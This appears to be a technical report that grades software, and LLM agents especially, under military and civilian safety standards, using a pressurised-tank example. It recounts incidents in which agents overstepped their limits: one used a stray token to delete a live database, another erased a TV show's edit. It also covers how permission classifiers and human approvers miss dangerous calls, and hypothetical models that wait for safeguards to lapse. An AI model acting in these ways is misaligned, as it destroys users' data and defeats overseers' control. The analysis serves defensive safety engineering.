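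These grades depend on the estimates. If the switch fails one time in ten instead of one in 1,000, the software in design B needs SIL 3. If surges come once a century, even the software in design A drops to SIL 2. The military index would stay the same in both cases. Using it therefore wastes effort on software with a very good backup, but nobody can lower it by guessing optimistically about how reliable a switch is.

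Developers using ISO 26262 combine severity, exposure and controllability to set a level from A to D, with D the strictest. Exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous, and controllability is how easily the driver or others nearby could avoid the harm. The military software matrix has no counterpart to exposure. Suppose the tank holds a car's fuel. If surges can happen on almost any journey and the driver can do nothing, the vent function gets level D. If they can happen only during refuelling, which takes up less than 1% of the car's operating time, it gets level B.

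Despite its similar name, controllability differs from the military control category because it measures what people can do after the failure and ignores a pressure switch. Designers can account for the switch later by splitting the level D requirement between two independent parts. Koopman and Widen note that controllability is also awkward to assess for a vehicle with no driver.

| Rules | Design A: no backup | Design B: pressure switch | Design D: operator confirms, two relief devices |
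|---|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E | Index 1 | Index 1 | Index 2 |
| ARP4754 and DO-178C | Design not acceptable | As low as level C | As low as level C |
| IEC 61508, with the figures above | SIL 4 | SIL 1 | No SIL needed |
| ISO 26262, surges on any journey | Level D | Level D, shared with the switch | Depends on the credit given to the relief devices |

The standards agree that software with no backup deserves the most scrutiny or should not be used at all. They differ most on design B, where one good device backs up the software.

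The standards also differ on what a grade means. A SIL comes with a target failure rate, but DO-178C, as Daniels and Tudor point out, warns engineers not to infer a failure rate from a software level. The military index is closer to aviation practice in this respect.

### The US rules for commercial launches

The civilian rules most like the military scheme are those for private rocket launches. The FAA (2026) announced in March that it now licenses these launches entirely under one set of rules, Part 450. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, gives the text in force in August 2026. Under § 450.141, an operator must grade each software item by how much control it has over dangers to the public and by how much harm those dangers could do. The rule covers software that could be dangerous through "intended operation" as well as through failure, which partly answers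 Leveson's objection.

The FAA lets applicants choose how to grade their software. Its guidance accepts the control categories of MIL-STD-882E, similar ones from NASA, or a standard for the systems that destroy a rocket if it strays off course. Applicants can also treat all the software as highly critical, or grade it by fault tolerance, meaning how many independent faults, beyond one in the software, an accident would need. In the tank example, the software would have zero fault tolerance in design A, single fault tolerance in design B, and dual fault tolerance in design D if the relief devices were independent. The pressure switch in design B improves the software's grade under this method, but not under the military index when the outcome is Catastrophic.

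The fault tolerance method also classifies software that provides information by how easily an operator could notice an error, which the military definitions do not do. Software is "critical informational" if the operator could not readily tell that its output was wrong, as with a pressure display stuck at a believable number. It is "informational" if the error would be evident, as with a display that goes blank.

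The FAA's guidance copies faults from the military categories, including the note that seems to reverse the time an operator has and the time the operator needs. It also reproduces the NASA categories from a 2004 guidebook, in which hazard control actions "do not exceed time needed" for an adequate response, so the apparent mix-up is older than the 2010 military handbook.

Other parts of the launch rules are stricter. In the FAA's suggested severity table, putting one member of the public in hospital is Critical, whereas the military threshold is three people. But people supporting the launch are not part of the public, so a burst that killed only them would not count as Catastrophic in the FAA table. Testing of safety-critical software must involve a team from outside the development organisation, which the military matrix never requires by itself. The rules also require the system that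 ends a flight in trouble to have a design reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence. By the 3/n rule, an operator who relied on testing alone would need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

Launch companies find the FAA's software section, § 450.141, burdensome. In its *Recommendation Report* (2026), the Aerospace Rulemaking Committee, drawn from industry and government, asked the FAA to delete the section and cover software under its general hazard analysis. If the FAA keeps the section, the committee wants operators to set criticality after accounting for mitigations. It says FAA reviewers make applicants grade software as though its safeguards did not exist, contrary to military practice.

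The committee is right about military practice when the safeguards are independent, since they affect the control category, though not the severity. FAA guidance on fault tolerance also takes independent faults into account, so if the complaint is accurate, reviewers are stricter than their guidance. But the committee also wants credit for mitigations built into the software item itself, which goes further than MIL-STD-882E. Under its proposal, a check inside the vent controller's own program could lower the controller's grade, even though the check would stop working whenever the program froze.

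## Where would a model that issues tool calls fall?

The launch committee wants credit for safety checks that are part of the software they guard. The same issue arises when a language model runs equipment, because most of the checks on its actions are software too. A language model only produces text, so it affects equipment through tool calls, which are structured requests that other software carries out. Developers use the term "agent" for a model that works through a task by making a series of tool calls.

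### From text to valve

Suppose an engineer replaces the tank's controller with a language model. A program around the model, which developers often call a harness, runs this cycle:

1. It sends the model its instructions, the latest pressure reading and a list of tools.
2. The model writes a request, for example for the tool "set vent" with the value "open".
3. The harness parses the request, picking out the tool's name and values, and rejects anything in the wrong format.
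4. It checks whether the call has permission. A fixed rule, a person or a second model may decide.
5. It runs the tool with a credential, such as a password or token, that the valve's computer accepts.
6. It adds the result to the model's next input, and the cycle starts again.

A mistake at any of these steps could burst the tank. The model may request the wrong valve position or make no request. The harness may discard an otherwise correct request because of a missing bracket, or the tool may report success when the valve has not moved. The grade for "vent the tank" therefore has to cover the harness and the tool as well as the model.

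*Tool & API Invocation Controls* (2026), an entry in the *Secure Controls Framework* catalogue of security controls, lists four checks for step 4 and the steps around it: format validation, rate limiting, access control and output validation. These checks are useful, but a request to open the vent can pass all of them while a technician is standing beside the outlet.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a more elaborate check that the AI company built for its coding agent. Read-only tools run immediately, as do edits to files in the user's project, which the user can undo. Most other calls go to a second model, a classifier. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to err towards blocking, and reasons at length only about the calls it flags.

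The classifier sees the user's messages and the tool calls. It does not see the agent's explanations, which could bias its judgement, or the results of earlier calls, which could contain an attacker's instructions. That is sensible for coding, but on the tank the classifier would not see the pressure reading, because the reading is the result of a tool call. It could tell whether the user had asked for the vent to open but not whether opening it was safe.

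### One model, many functions

Under Whitford's definition of a software function, a model with ten tools performs at least ten functions, and the model as a whole has no single category. For the tank, reading the pressure, moving the vent and ordering gas each need their own rows in the functional hazard analysis.

What a tool can do depends partly on the credential it uses, so its name alone isn't enough to tell. On 24 April 2026, the date in the AI Incident Database's record *Railway API*, a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was working in a test copy of the system at PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. The agent found a token on a developer's machine and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the cloud provider. This also deleted the live database and its backups.

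The founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the company had made the token for changing web domains, but that the token could also delete live storage. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported a 30-hour outage. Railway, the provider, later recovered the data, according to Mahmoud Abdelwahab on its blog.

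An analyst who relied on the token's purpose would have missed the deletion. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities recommend searching for undocumented functions, and for an agent that search has to include the permissions on every credential it can reach.

The category of the same deletion also depended on the route. Customers who deleted a volume on Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but when a program sent the command directly, the volume was deleted immediately. If the loss counts as a mishap, the direct route was in category 1. In *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), Railway announced the same 48-hour window for programs. This required no change to the model, and it could move the function to category 2 if somebody has planned how to notice a wrong deletion within that time.

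### Five ways to connect a model to the tank

The five designs below are hypothetical. Their grades are inferences from the Department of Defense's definitions, which do not mention AI.

With **direct execution**, the harness moves the vent as soon as the model issues the tool call. The pump can burst the tank in two seconds, as in design A, and there is no relief valve. Nothing could intervene, so the function is in category 1. The category depends on what happens after a mistake, so it would stay the same even if the model made fewer mistakes than the old controller.

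The next design adds **a delay and an independent limit check**. Its slower pump takes twenty minutes to reach bursting pressure, and the harness holds every call for one minute. A separate device with its own sensor blocks any call to close the vent when pressure is high, and cuts the pump's power at a set limit. This function is in category 2.

The delay helps only if something uses the time to intervene. The device also has to monitor the tank, because if it only inspected calls, it could catch a wrong one but do nothing when the model failed to issue a call to open the vent. A delay can also add a danger, since an urgent call to open the vent would have to wait.

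In the design with **approval by a person**, the valve moves only after an operator accepts the call, and the tank has no relief devices. As with the earlier confirmation button, the function can be in category 2 if the operator has a separate way to notice a missing call and time to act on it. Otherwise it is in category 1.

The fourth design has **approval and two relief devices**, the spring-loaded valve and bursting disc from design D. If the devices are independent and the model has no tool that can disable them, this function is in category 3.

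With **read-only access**, the model can see the pressure but its credential does not let it change anything. If it writes a monthly summary that staff use to order gas, and the tank has both relief devices, the function is in category 4. It would need a higher grade if people relied on the model's output in an emergency.

| Design | Category | Index if a burst is Catastrophic | Index if a burst is Critical |
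|---|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Delay and independent limit check | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Approval by a person | 2 at best, otherwise 1 | 1 | 2 at best, otherwise 1 |
| Approval and two relief devices | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Read-only access | 4 | 3 | 4 |

### Why approval does not earn category 3

Adding a human approver would not by itself move the third design into category 3. A person who approves each call completes the command, but category 3 also requires "redundant, independent fault tolerant mechanisms for each defined hazardous condition", which approval cannot provide.

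If the model fails to issue the call to open the vent, even a perfect approver has nothing to approve, and adding more approvers does not help. An operator who watches a separate gauge and opens the vent by hand does protect against this failure, but that is a different job from approving calls, and it is still only one safeguard.

For some functions, a missing call is harmless, as when an agent fails to delete an old database. Approval then addresses the only hazardous condition, which is a wrong deletion, but one person is not a redundant set of safeguards. A stronger design would add a 48-hour undo window and a backup that the agent's credentials cannot reach. With a person completing each deletion and two independent ways to recover the data, the function could be in category 3.

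The words "for each defined hazardous condition" also limit the fourth tank design. The relief devices prevent a burst, but they don't protect a technician in the path of the gas. The operator is the only safeguard against that failure, so it is in category 2 at best. Because its severity is Marginal, its index is 3 in either category 1 or category 2, and the function keeps the index of 2 set by the burst, which is stricter.

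When a mistake could kill, approval without other safeguards leaves the index at 1, the same as direct execution. Once the relief devices are in place, approval matters because, on the strict reading, the tank can't move from category 2 to category 3 without it.

### How well do people check the calls?

The tank's safety depends on how carefully a person checks the calls, though the control category does not. The best recent evidence about such checking comes from coding agents, which often ask for permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts, and the company had earlier reported 93%. Most of the calls are probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. Users do push back when they have something substantial to judge, rejecting 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

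The company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The published totals are enough to work out how often the two failed together:

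| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The classifier missed 116 commands, and requiring a tester's approval as well would have cut that only to 110. The testers refused about 15% of the commands the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed. The testers and the classifier therefore tended to miss the same commands, so multiplying their separate miss rates would slightly underestimate how often both missed a command.

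Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers had none of their own systems at risk. An operator who receives one call a day to vent a dangerous tank would probably read it more carefully. Even so, the testers' error rate was far higher than engineers usually assume. Smith set operator errors at one in 1,000 in a fault tree, while these testers let through 864 in 1,000.

Suppose the two relief devices fail together in 5.1 surges out of 100,000, as in the earlier example with shared causes, and the only other protection is an approver as inattentive as the testers. The approver lowers the chance of a burst after a wrong call from 5.1 to about 4.4 in 100,000, so nearly all the protection comes from the hardware. To claim credit for its approvers, a programme could plant false calls in drills and record how many they refuse.

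The classifier cannot replace hardware either. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, pointed out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. An earlier test used 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic says the classifier cannot replace careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

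Users also tend to require approval less often as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, covering a February 2026 Anthropic study, reports that new users let the agent run without any approval in about 20% of sessions. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports a figure of more than 40% for users with about 750 sessions.

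Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns versus 5% for new users, according to the Greek Courier's copy of *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). They seem to move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That could support placing the agent in category 2 when users have time to intervene, but not when it issues a deletion that takes effect at once.

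In Anthropic's August figures, a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks. If a function's category assumes that someone approves each call, the category is wrong for any session in which the user has turned approval off. Analysts should grade the function at the least protected setting a user can choose, or the programme should lock the setting.

Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, describe the same fatigue at Cursor, where people stop reading approval prompts carefully after seeing enough of them. Asking for approval only on calls that matter would probably help more than telling people to pay attention.

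### Tools that can do almost anything

A command shell runs whatever text command it receives, so analysts can't categorize it by its usual use. They need to list everything the shell's account can reach, including files, other computers on the network and stored credentials, then give the shell the strictest index that anything on the list would require. A shell that an agent uses to write weekly reports would have index 1 if it could also send commands to the tank's valve and nothing else could stop a burst.

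Permissions that look narrow can be broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of command-line users let the agent run any shell command, and another 43% let it run any program in a language such as Python. The company treats these rules as practically equivalent because a Python program can issue shell commands. Its automatic mode suspends both kinds of rule so that the classifier still checks the calls, though Anthropic acknowledges that its list of such rules is inevitably incomplete.

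The better remedy is to reduce what the shell can reach. Engineers can run it on a separate machine with no route to the valve and no stored tokens. The barrier then needs the scrutiny instead. The Department of Defense's definition of a safety-critical item includes hardware or software that mitigates a Catastrophic or Critical hazard, so a firewall between the shell and the valve would qualify. AI agents have escaped from test environments and reached outside systems, so engineers should test the barrier against an agent that is trying to get past it.

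### Harmless calls that add up

Some calls are dangerous only in combination. Suppose the model has one tool that closes the isolation valve below the relief devices for maintenance, and another that starts the pump to fill the tank. If the model closes the valve and later starts the pump without reopening the valve, both relief devices are cut off from the tank as the pressure begins to rise.

Analysts can deal with this by treating the sequence as one function, "fill the tank with its relief devices isolated", and giving both tools that function's index. The joint services' prompt about functions that happen out of sequence should help them find such cases. But with dozens of general tools, nobody can list every sequence.

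*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a cumulative limit on irreversible actions by military AI agents. Each tool call gets a score from 0 to 1 for how irreversible it is, and the agent must stop for fresh approval when the total reaches a budget set by the commander. The agent must also show its planned calls and how much of the budget they would use. That may suit human reviewers, since Claude Code users reject plans much more often than single calls.

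A budget would catch a long series of small commitments but miss the tank example. Closing a valve and starting a pump are both easy to reverse, so they might score 0.1 each and use 0.2 of a budget of 5. The danger comes from combining them, which a sum of the scores doesn't reflect. An interlock that stops the pump whenever the isolation valve is closed would prevent the accident without scoring.

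### Several agents on one tank

Two agents can cause an accident even when each stays within its own limits. Suppose the tank's vent can release 10 kilograms of gas a minute, and two agents each control a pump that feeds the tank. Each agent may add up to 6 kilograms a minute, which the vent can handle. If both pump at their limits, they add 12 kilograms a minute and the pressure rises. Checking each agent separately would not reveal the problem, so the limit has to apply to the total flow into the tank.

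Sahoo makes a similar allowance for groups. In an illustrative scenario with eight surveillance drones, each drone has a budget of 5 and the group has a budget of 25. The individual budgets total 40, so the group reaches its limit when the drones have spent about 3 each on average. The paper does not report a test on real drones.

Agents can also give each other work. In Claude Code, a main agent can hand part of a task to a subagent. To the classifier monitoring the subagent, the main agent's instruction looks like a message from the user, so an action that no person requested can appear fully authorized. Anthropic therefore checks the task when the main agent hands it over and reviews the subagent's actions when it finishes. The first check can block the task, but the second only adds a warning, so it can't prevent the subagent from opening a vent.

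An agent that approves another agent's calls might count as a control entity, since the department's guide for unmanned systems includes software in that term. Counting it as an independent safeguard is harder to justify, because different models often make the same errors. Adding an agent is also a reason to regrade the existing functions, as was the change when the central filling system began to read the service dates.

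### Losses that are only digital

In October 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore) reported that an agent had deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality competition. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* said that the agent had access to the production server and erased months of work. The incident caused no injuries or equipment damage.

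The control categories fit such a case badly because the definitions for software that gives commands refer to "hardware systems, subsystems, or components". Read literally, they might put the agent in category 5. It seems fairer to treat the storage as the hardware under the agent's control and grade the loss in money, since deleting a file changes the contents of a disk, which is hardware, and the Department of Defense counts loss of property as a mishap.

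The definition of monetary loss creates another difficulty. It lists the cost of repairing or replacing equipment and facilities, environmental cleanup, injuries, environmental liabilities and fines, but not the cost of recreating data or the income a business loses while its systems are down. On a strict count, the lost season might therefore cost almost nothing.

If the cost of recreating the work does count, the result changes a great deal. If re-editing the season cost a hypothetical $2 million, the loss would be Critical, and a function that deletes the season immediately, with no way to recover it, would have index 1. At $500,000 the loss would be Marginal and the index would be 3. A programme can avoid the argument by having its approving authority agree in advance that recreating data counts as a monetary loss.

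Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), some of whom work in the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office, say in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* that much of the risk literature was not written for non-physical harm. They define harm as an undesirable impact on people, property, the environment, society or the mission, which would cover a deleted database. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) cites earlier work that adapted MIL-STD-882E to language models with new severity categories. Such categories would help with the severity side of the matrix, but each tool still needs a grade on the control side.

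### Harm that a model causes on purpose

The Department of Defense's definition of a mishap includes the word "unintentional." Suppose a model holds the vent shut because a burst would serve some goal it acquired in training. If that counts as an intention, the burst might not be a mishap, and the scheme might not apply.

"Unintentional" more naturally refers to the people responsible for the system. The word excludes a weapon's deliberate effects from the accident figures, and nobody who built or ran the tank wanted it to burst. On this reading, the model's goal is a causal factor, like a coding mistake. Kapusta and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by dropping "unintentional" from their definition of a mishap.

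Sabotage by a person is less clear, because somebody did intend the harm. An attacker might hide instructions in a maintenance record that the model reads. Military programmes may assign this to their security staff, but the vent would still need the same safeguards. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: excessive zeal, honest mistakes, an attacker's instructions and a goal of its own. Its answer to all four is to block the action. When it wrote the list, it said it did not see agents pursuing their own goals in practice.

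Whether a hazardous command comes from a coding mistake or a model's intent doesn't change the control category, but it does affect what counts as an independent safeguard. Unlike a coding mistake, a model trying to cause a burst might wait until the relief valve is out of service, or use another tool to close the isolation valve. Multiplying the probabilities in the fault tree would then be invalid, because the surge and the loss of protection would no longer be independent. Safeguards against deliberate harm therefore need to be out of the model's reach, and the model should not be able to learn when they are out of service.

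### Other ways of grading agents

The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Military Standard on Software Control Levels* describes the control categories as newly relevant now that language models are taking on jobs that people used to supervise, but it doesn't classify any agent. It shortens category 3 to software that is not in direct control, where there is time to check its suggestion by independent methods. Under that summary, a model could fall in category 3 if a person with a separate gauge approved each call. The full definition rules this out because it also requires redundant safeguards.

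The Secure Controls Framework uses a scheme more like the military matrix. Under its entry on AI agent categorization (2026), organisations assign agents to classes by factors such as intended use, autonomy, access and potential impact. The class determines the testing rigor, approvals, monitoring and oversight. Including access is useful, since it would have drawn attention to the PocketOS token. But giving a whole agent a single class would mean either testing its pressure-reading tool as rigorously as the vent, or testing the vent too little.

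Code.mil's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, US defence guidance for software teams, avoids that problem by limiting what an agent may do for each task. This is close to grading each tool separately, though one task can involve several tools. The guidance also covers several agents working under a human team lead. A team could use the task limits to decide which tools to provide, then use the control categories to decide how much analysis each tool needs.

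Sahoo's framework differs more, because it measures human control while the system is running. Its score is the lowest of six measures, such as how far the agent follows corrections and how recently the operator confirmed its status. As the score falls, the agent is first limited to actions it can reverse and eventually barred from acting independently. In the drone scenario, false sensor data and a partly ignored correction lower the score from 0.92 to 0.58, and the drones may then take only reversible actions.

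A control category stays the same until someone reassesses it, so a score like this could show when an approver has stopped providing real control. The score could not justify a lower index for the vent, because the analysis has to cover the most freedom the agent can have, and the model would still have the vent tool whenever the score was high.

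## Where would a model that only advises a person fall?

A model without tools cannot open the tank's vent, but it can wrongly report to the operator that the pressure is normal. Its grade depends on what people do with its output and what else they can consult. It can fall anywhere from category 2, where someone must act on the output at once, to category 5, where the output doesn't affect safety. Like the gradings for tool calls, those below are inferred from the definitions.

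### Four kinds of advice

Suppose a fault at the gas plant sets off 200 alarms in a minute, and a model condenses them into three lines for the operator, who has ten minutes to open the vent by hand. If the screen shows only those lines, a summary that omits the pressure alarm lets the tank burst. The summarizing function is therefore in category 2, like the alarm in design C, and has index 1.

Keeping the full alarm list on a second screen helps less than it seems to, because the list and the summary draw on the same alarm network, and one network fault could blank both. For category 3, the Department of Defense requires several independent mechanisms for "each hazardous condition, detection and display". With the two relief devices, and a separate gauge and alarm that have their own sensor, the summary could be in category 3, with index 2.

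A second model might suggest drug doses to doctors in a military hospital, where a dose ten times too high could kill. Safeguards include a pharmacist who calculates the dose separately and an infusion pump that won't deliver a dose above a fixed limit. But the pump can't detect a dangerous combination of drugs. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) describes a study in which ChatGPT reported no interaction between the Covid treatment Paxlovid and the heart drug verapamil, although Paxlovid can raise verapamil to dangerous levels.

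To reach category 3, the hospital would therefore need a second safeguard against interactions, such as a separate program that checks for them. Without it, the pharmacist is the only protection against that failure, and the function belongs in category 2. The editorial *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone* calls for pharmacists to oversee such systems. The separate calculation matters because a pharmacist who starts from the model's figure may repeat its mistake. A medic who treats a casualty alone and has only minutes to act on the suggested dose has no such check, so the same model belongs in category 2 there.

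The third model plans maintenance, reading service records and proposing when to inspect the tank's relief devices. Nobody has to act within minutes, but if the model postpones both inspections for years, both devices may corrode shut, so they can't count as safeguards against its mistakes. If nobody compares the plan with anything else, the function, like the slow alarm, fits none of the definitions exactly, and category 2 is again the closest fit. If an inspector sets the dates and the model only chooses which crew goes, the function could be in category 4.

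The last case is a general chatbot that a technician asks how to replace the spring-loaded valve while the tank is under pressure. A wrong answer could kill the technician. If the chatbot is a public website, it probably has no grade, because analysts grade the functions of a particular system and nobody has listed the website as part of the tank system. The facility would have to control the danger through its own procedures.

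If the site provides the chatbot for writing emails, an analyst would probably have put it in category 5, which requires no safety testing. That category is wrong once the technician asks the chatbot about a hazardous job. If the chatbot is the technician's only source for the job, category 2 is the closest fit, although that category assumes an immediate response and the technician may have hours to decide. An approved written procedure, a supervisor's permit and a physical lock that keeps the valve in place until the pressure is zero could together justify category 3.

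The worst outcome in every row of the next table is a death, which is Catastrophic.

| Advice | Arrangement | Category | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm summary | Replaces the alarm list; the operator has ten minutes | 2 | 1 |
| Alarm summary | Separate gauge and alarm, two relief devices | 3 | 2 |
| Drug dose | A lone medic must act within minutes | 2 | 1 |
| Drug dose | Two independent checks for each kind of error | 3 | 2 |
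| Maintenance plan | Nobody checks the inspection dates | 2, as the closest fit | 1 |
| Maintenance plan | An inspector sets the dates and the model picks the crew | 4 | 3 |
| Chatbot | The only source for a hazardous job | 2, as the closest fit | 1 |
| Chatbot | Staff use it only for emails | 5 | 5 |

### The dispute over category 4

Some Navy engineers would not accept index 3 for the maintenance plan. In *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021) say that software belongs in category 3 or a more demanding category if it provides safety-critical information and could contribute to a Catastrophic hazard. It would therefore always need at least the work for index 2. However, the department's matrix assigns index 3 to category 4 software with a Catastrophic outcome.

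Nagy and Sivapragasam don't explain their reading, but it agrees with Whitford's literal reading of "safety-related", which limits category 4 to Marginal and Negligible mishaps. If a wrong crew assignment could contribute to a burst, the plan is safety-critical information and belongs in category 3; otherwise, the plan's worst outcome isn't Catastrophic.

On the other hand, the matrix that contains the disputed entry is as binding as the definitions. Severity ratings ignore safeguards, so a function can be rated Catastrophic even if its error could cause a death only after several other things went wrong. Category 4 is reasonable for such a function. The choice of category affects how much the work costs and who may accept the risk of skipping it.

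The definition of category 4 also depends on whether an operator must act to avoid a mishap, which leaves out mishaps that people cause by acting. This gap matters more for AI advice than the dispute over "safety-related". *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on language models that look for security flaws in code, summarises the usual distinction between errors of omission, where people miss a problem that the automated aid did not flag, and errors of commission, where they follow its incorrect advice.

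The dose suggestion could pass the test for category 4 whenever withholding the drug is safe, even though following a wrong suggestion could kill the patient. An analyst should therefore ask what would happen if the advice never came and what would happen if someone believed wrong advice. If either would lead to a death that little else would prevent, category 4 is too lenient.

The second question is harder to answer for a language model than for older software. The graph in design E can go wrong only by showing wrong pressures. A model that writes the same monthly summary might wrongly add that staff can safely close the isolation valve below the relief devices to stop a small leak. Unless something limits what the summary can contain, category 3 is easier to defend.

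### How medical regulators grade advice

Medical regulators have a separate grade for advice that steers a decision. In 2014 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum published a framework for software that serves as a medical device. It grades software from I to IV, with IV the strictest, based on how serious the patient's situation is and what the output is for.

Software informs clinical management if its output, such as a list of treatment options, won't trigger action soon. It drives clinical management if its output guides the next test or treatment. It treats or diagnoses if people will act on its output immediately or soon.

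| Patient's situation | Treats or diagnoses | Drives clinical management | Informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

For a critically ill patient, a list of possible drugs would probably be grade II, and a recommended dose that guides the doctor's next step would be grade III. The dose that the lone medic gives at once would be grade IV. Adding a pharmacist or a pump limit would not change these grades, whereas in the military scheme independent safeguards can move the function from category 2 to category 3. The medical method avoids arguments about whether a safeguard is independent, but a hospital can't lower the grade by adding a good one.

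The middle column is useful because it covers software that can steer a decision a doctor formally makes. The military definitions don't directly measure this influence. However, the medical grade depends on the manufacturer's stated purpose, so software that lists drug options may keep the grade for informing doctors even if they begin to treat the first drug on the list as an instruction.

### Does the person decide?

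People who use a model's advice generally say that they make the decision themselves. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* reports interviews with trainee general practitioners in Germany, most of whom said that responsibility stays with the physician. Three admitted that a model's output had come close to strongly influencing them.

Experiments give a better idea of how often this happens, and most recent ones come from medicine. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians each answer 16 dermatology questions. The physicians answered alone first, then could change their answers after seeing a language model's answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers after seeing the advice, but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

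The harm depended on whether the sources looked convincing. In 48 cases the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. The physician gave up the right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they judged that at least one source supported the model's answer, and in 2 of the 25 where none seemed to. The study did not assign convincing sources at random, so the questions in the first group may have been harder. Even so, a citation can make wrong advice more dangerous, because people take it as evidence that someone has checked the advice.

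Advice also improves decisions in medicine, though less reliably. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), one randomised trial found no significant improvement in diagnostic reasoning when physicians had access to GPT-4. In a later trial, physicians scored better on patient-care decisions but took longer. Reviews published in 2026 found that clinicians with a language model did better on average on several measures of diagnosis, but results varied widely between studies and the risk of bias was substantial.

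People trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosis. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, it averaged about 28 points on those cases. The trial had no group without AI, so it measures the harm from wrong advice but not whether physicians would have done better without the tool.

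Expertise seems to help, but the evidence conflicts on how much. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written breast imaging cases with an AI estimate of cancer risk that either agreed with the experts' opinion or contradicted it. In an earlier experiment described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI product.

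| Experiment | Readers | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Wrong advice hardly affected the advanced residents, but the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the cases right when the advice was wrong. One likely reason is that the first ten suggestions in Dratsch's experiment were always correct, so the radiologists had grounds to trust the system before it made errors. The residents also chose from text descriptions that already stated the findings, which made the advice easier to check. Each group had only ten residents, so the advanced residents'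 apparent immunity is weak evidence for counting expert operators as a safeguard.

In real clinics, people ignore much of the advice they get, including some that is harmful. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) studied a tool that clinicians at 16 Kenyan primary care clinics could call up during a consultation. Physicians reviewed 1,469 of these consultations from 2024 and found harmful recommendations in 115. They judged that the clinician had adopted 25 of these fully and 42 partly, or 58% in total.

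The tool also reduced or removed a risk in the clinician's own first notes in 118 consultations, and follow-up found no patient harmed by its recommendations. These counts favour the tool overall, though they don't compare how severe the errors were. The 58% still matters to a safety analyst, because a category 3 grade depends on something stopping the remaining errors.

Another real-world study found evidence to the contrary. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which a statistical classifier could not distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. The classifier would probably have detected large-scale copying, but it would be less likely to detect a few wrong suggestions that physicians accepted among many good ones.

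These figures suggest how much credit an analyst should give a person's judgement in the tank's fault tree. Physicians in the dermatology study gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the model was wrong, or about 35%. If an operator did the same, human judgement would reduce the danger from wrong advice by a factor of about three. With Smith's figure of one operator error in 1,000, the factor would be 1,000. Neither factor applies directly to the tank, but an analyst who wants to use 1,000 should test how operators respond to wrong advice.

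### What makes people check

*Trusting the Tool* reports that people over-rely on advice less when they decide before seeing it. Deciding first isn't enough by itself, because the physicians in the dermatology study recorded their own answers first and still gave up 17 correct ones.

Asking the model to explain its advice doesn't consistently reduce over-reliance and sometimes increases trust in wrong recommendations, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education. *Trusting the Tool* finds that explanations help when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task unaided. An operator can check a report of "pressure normal" against a gauge in seconds. Checking a maintenance plan against the service records may take hours, and a persuasive explanation of why an inspection can wait gives the reader a reason to skip that check.

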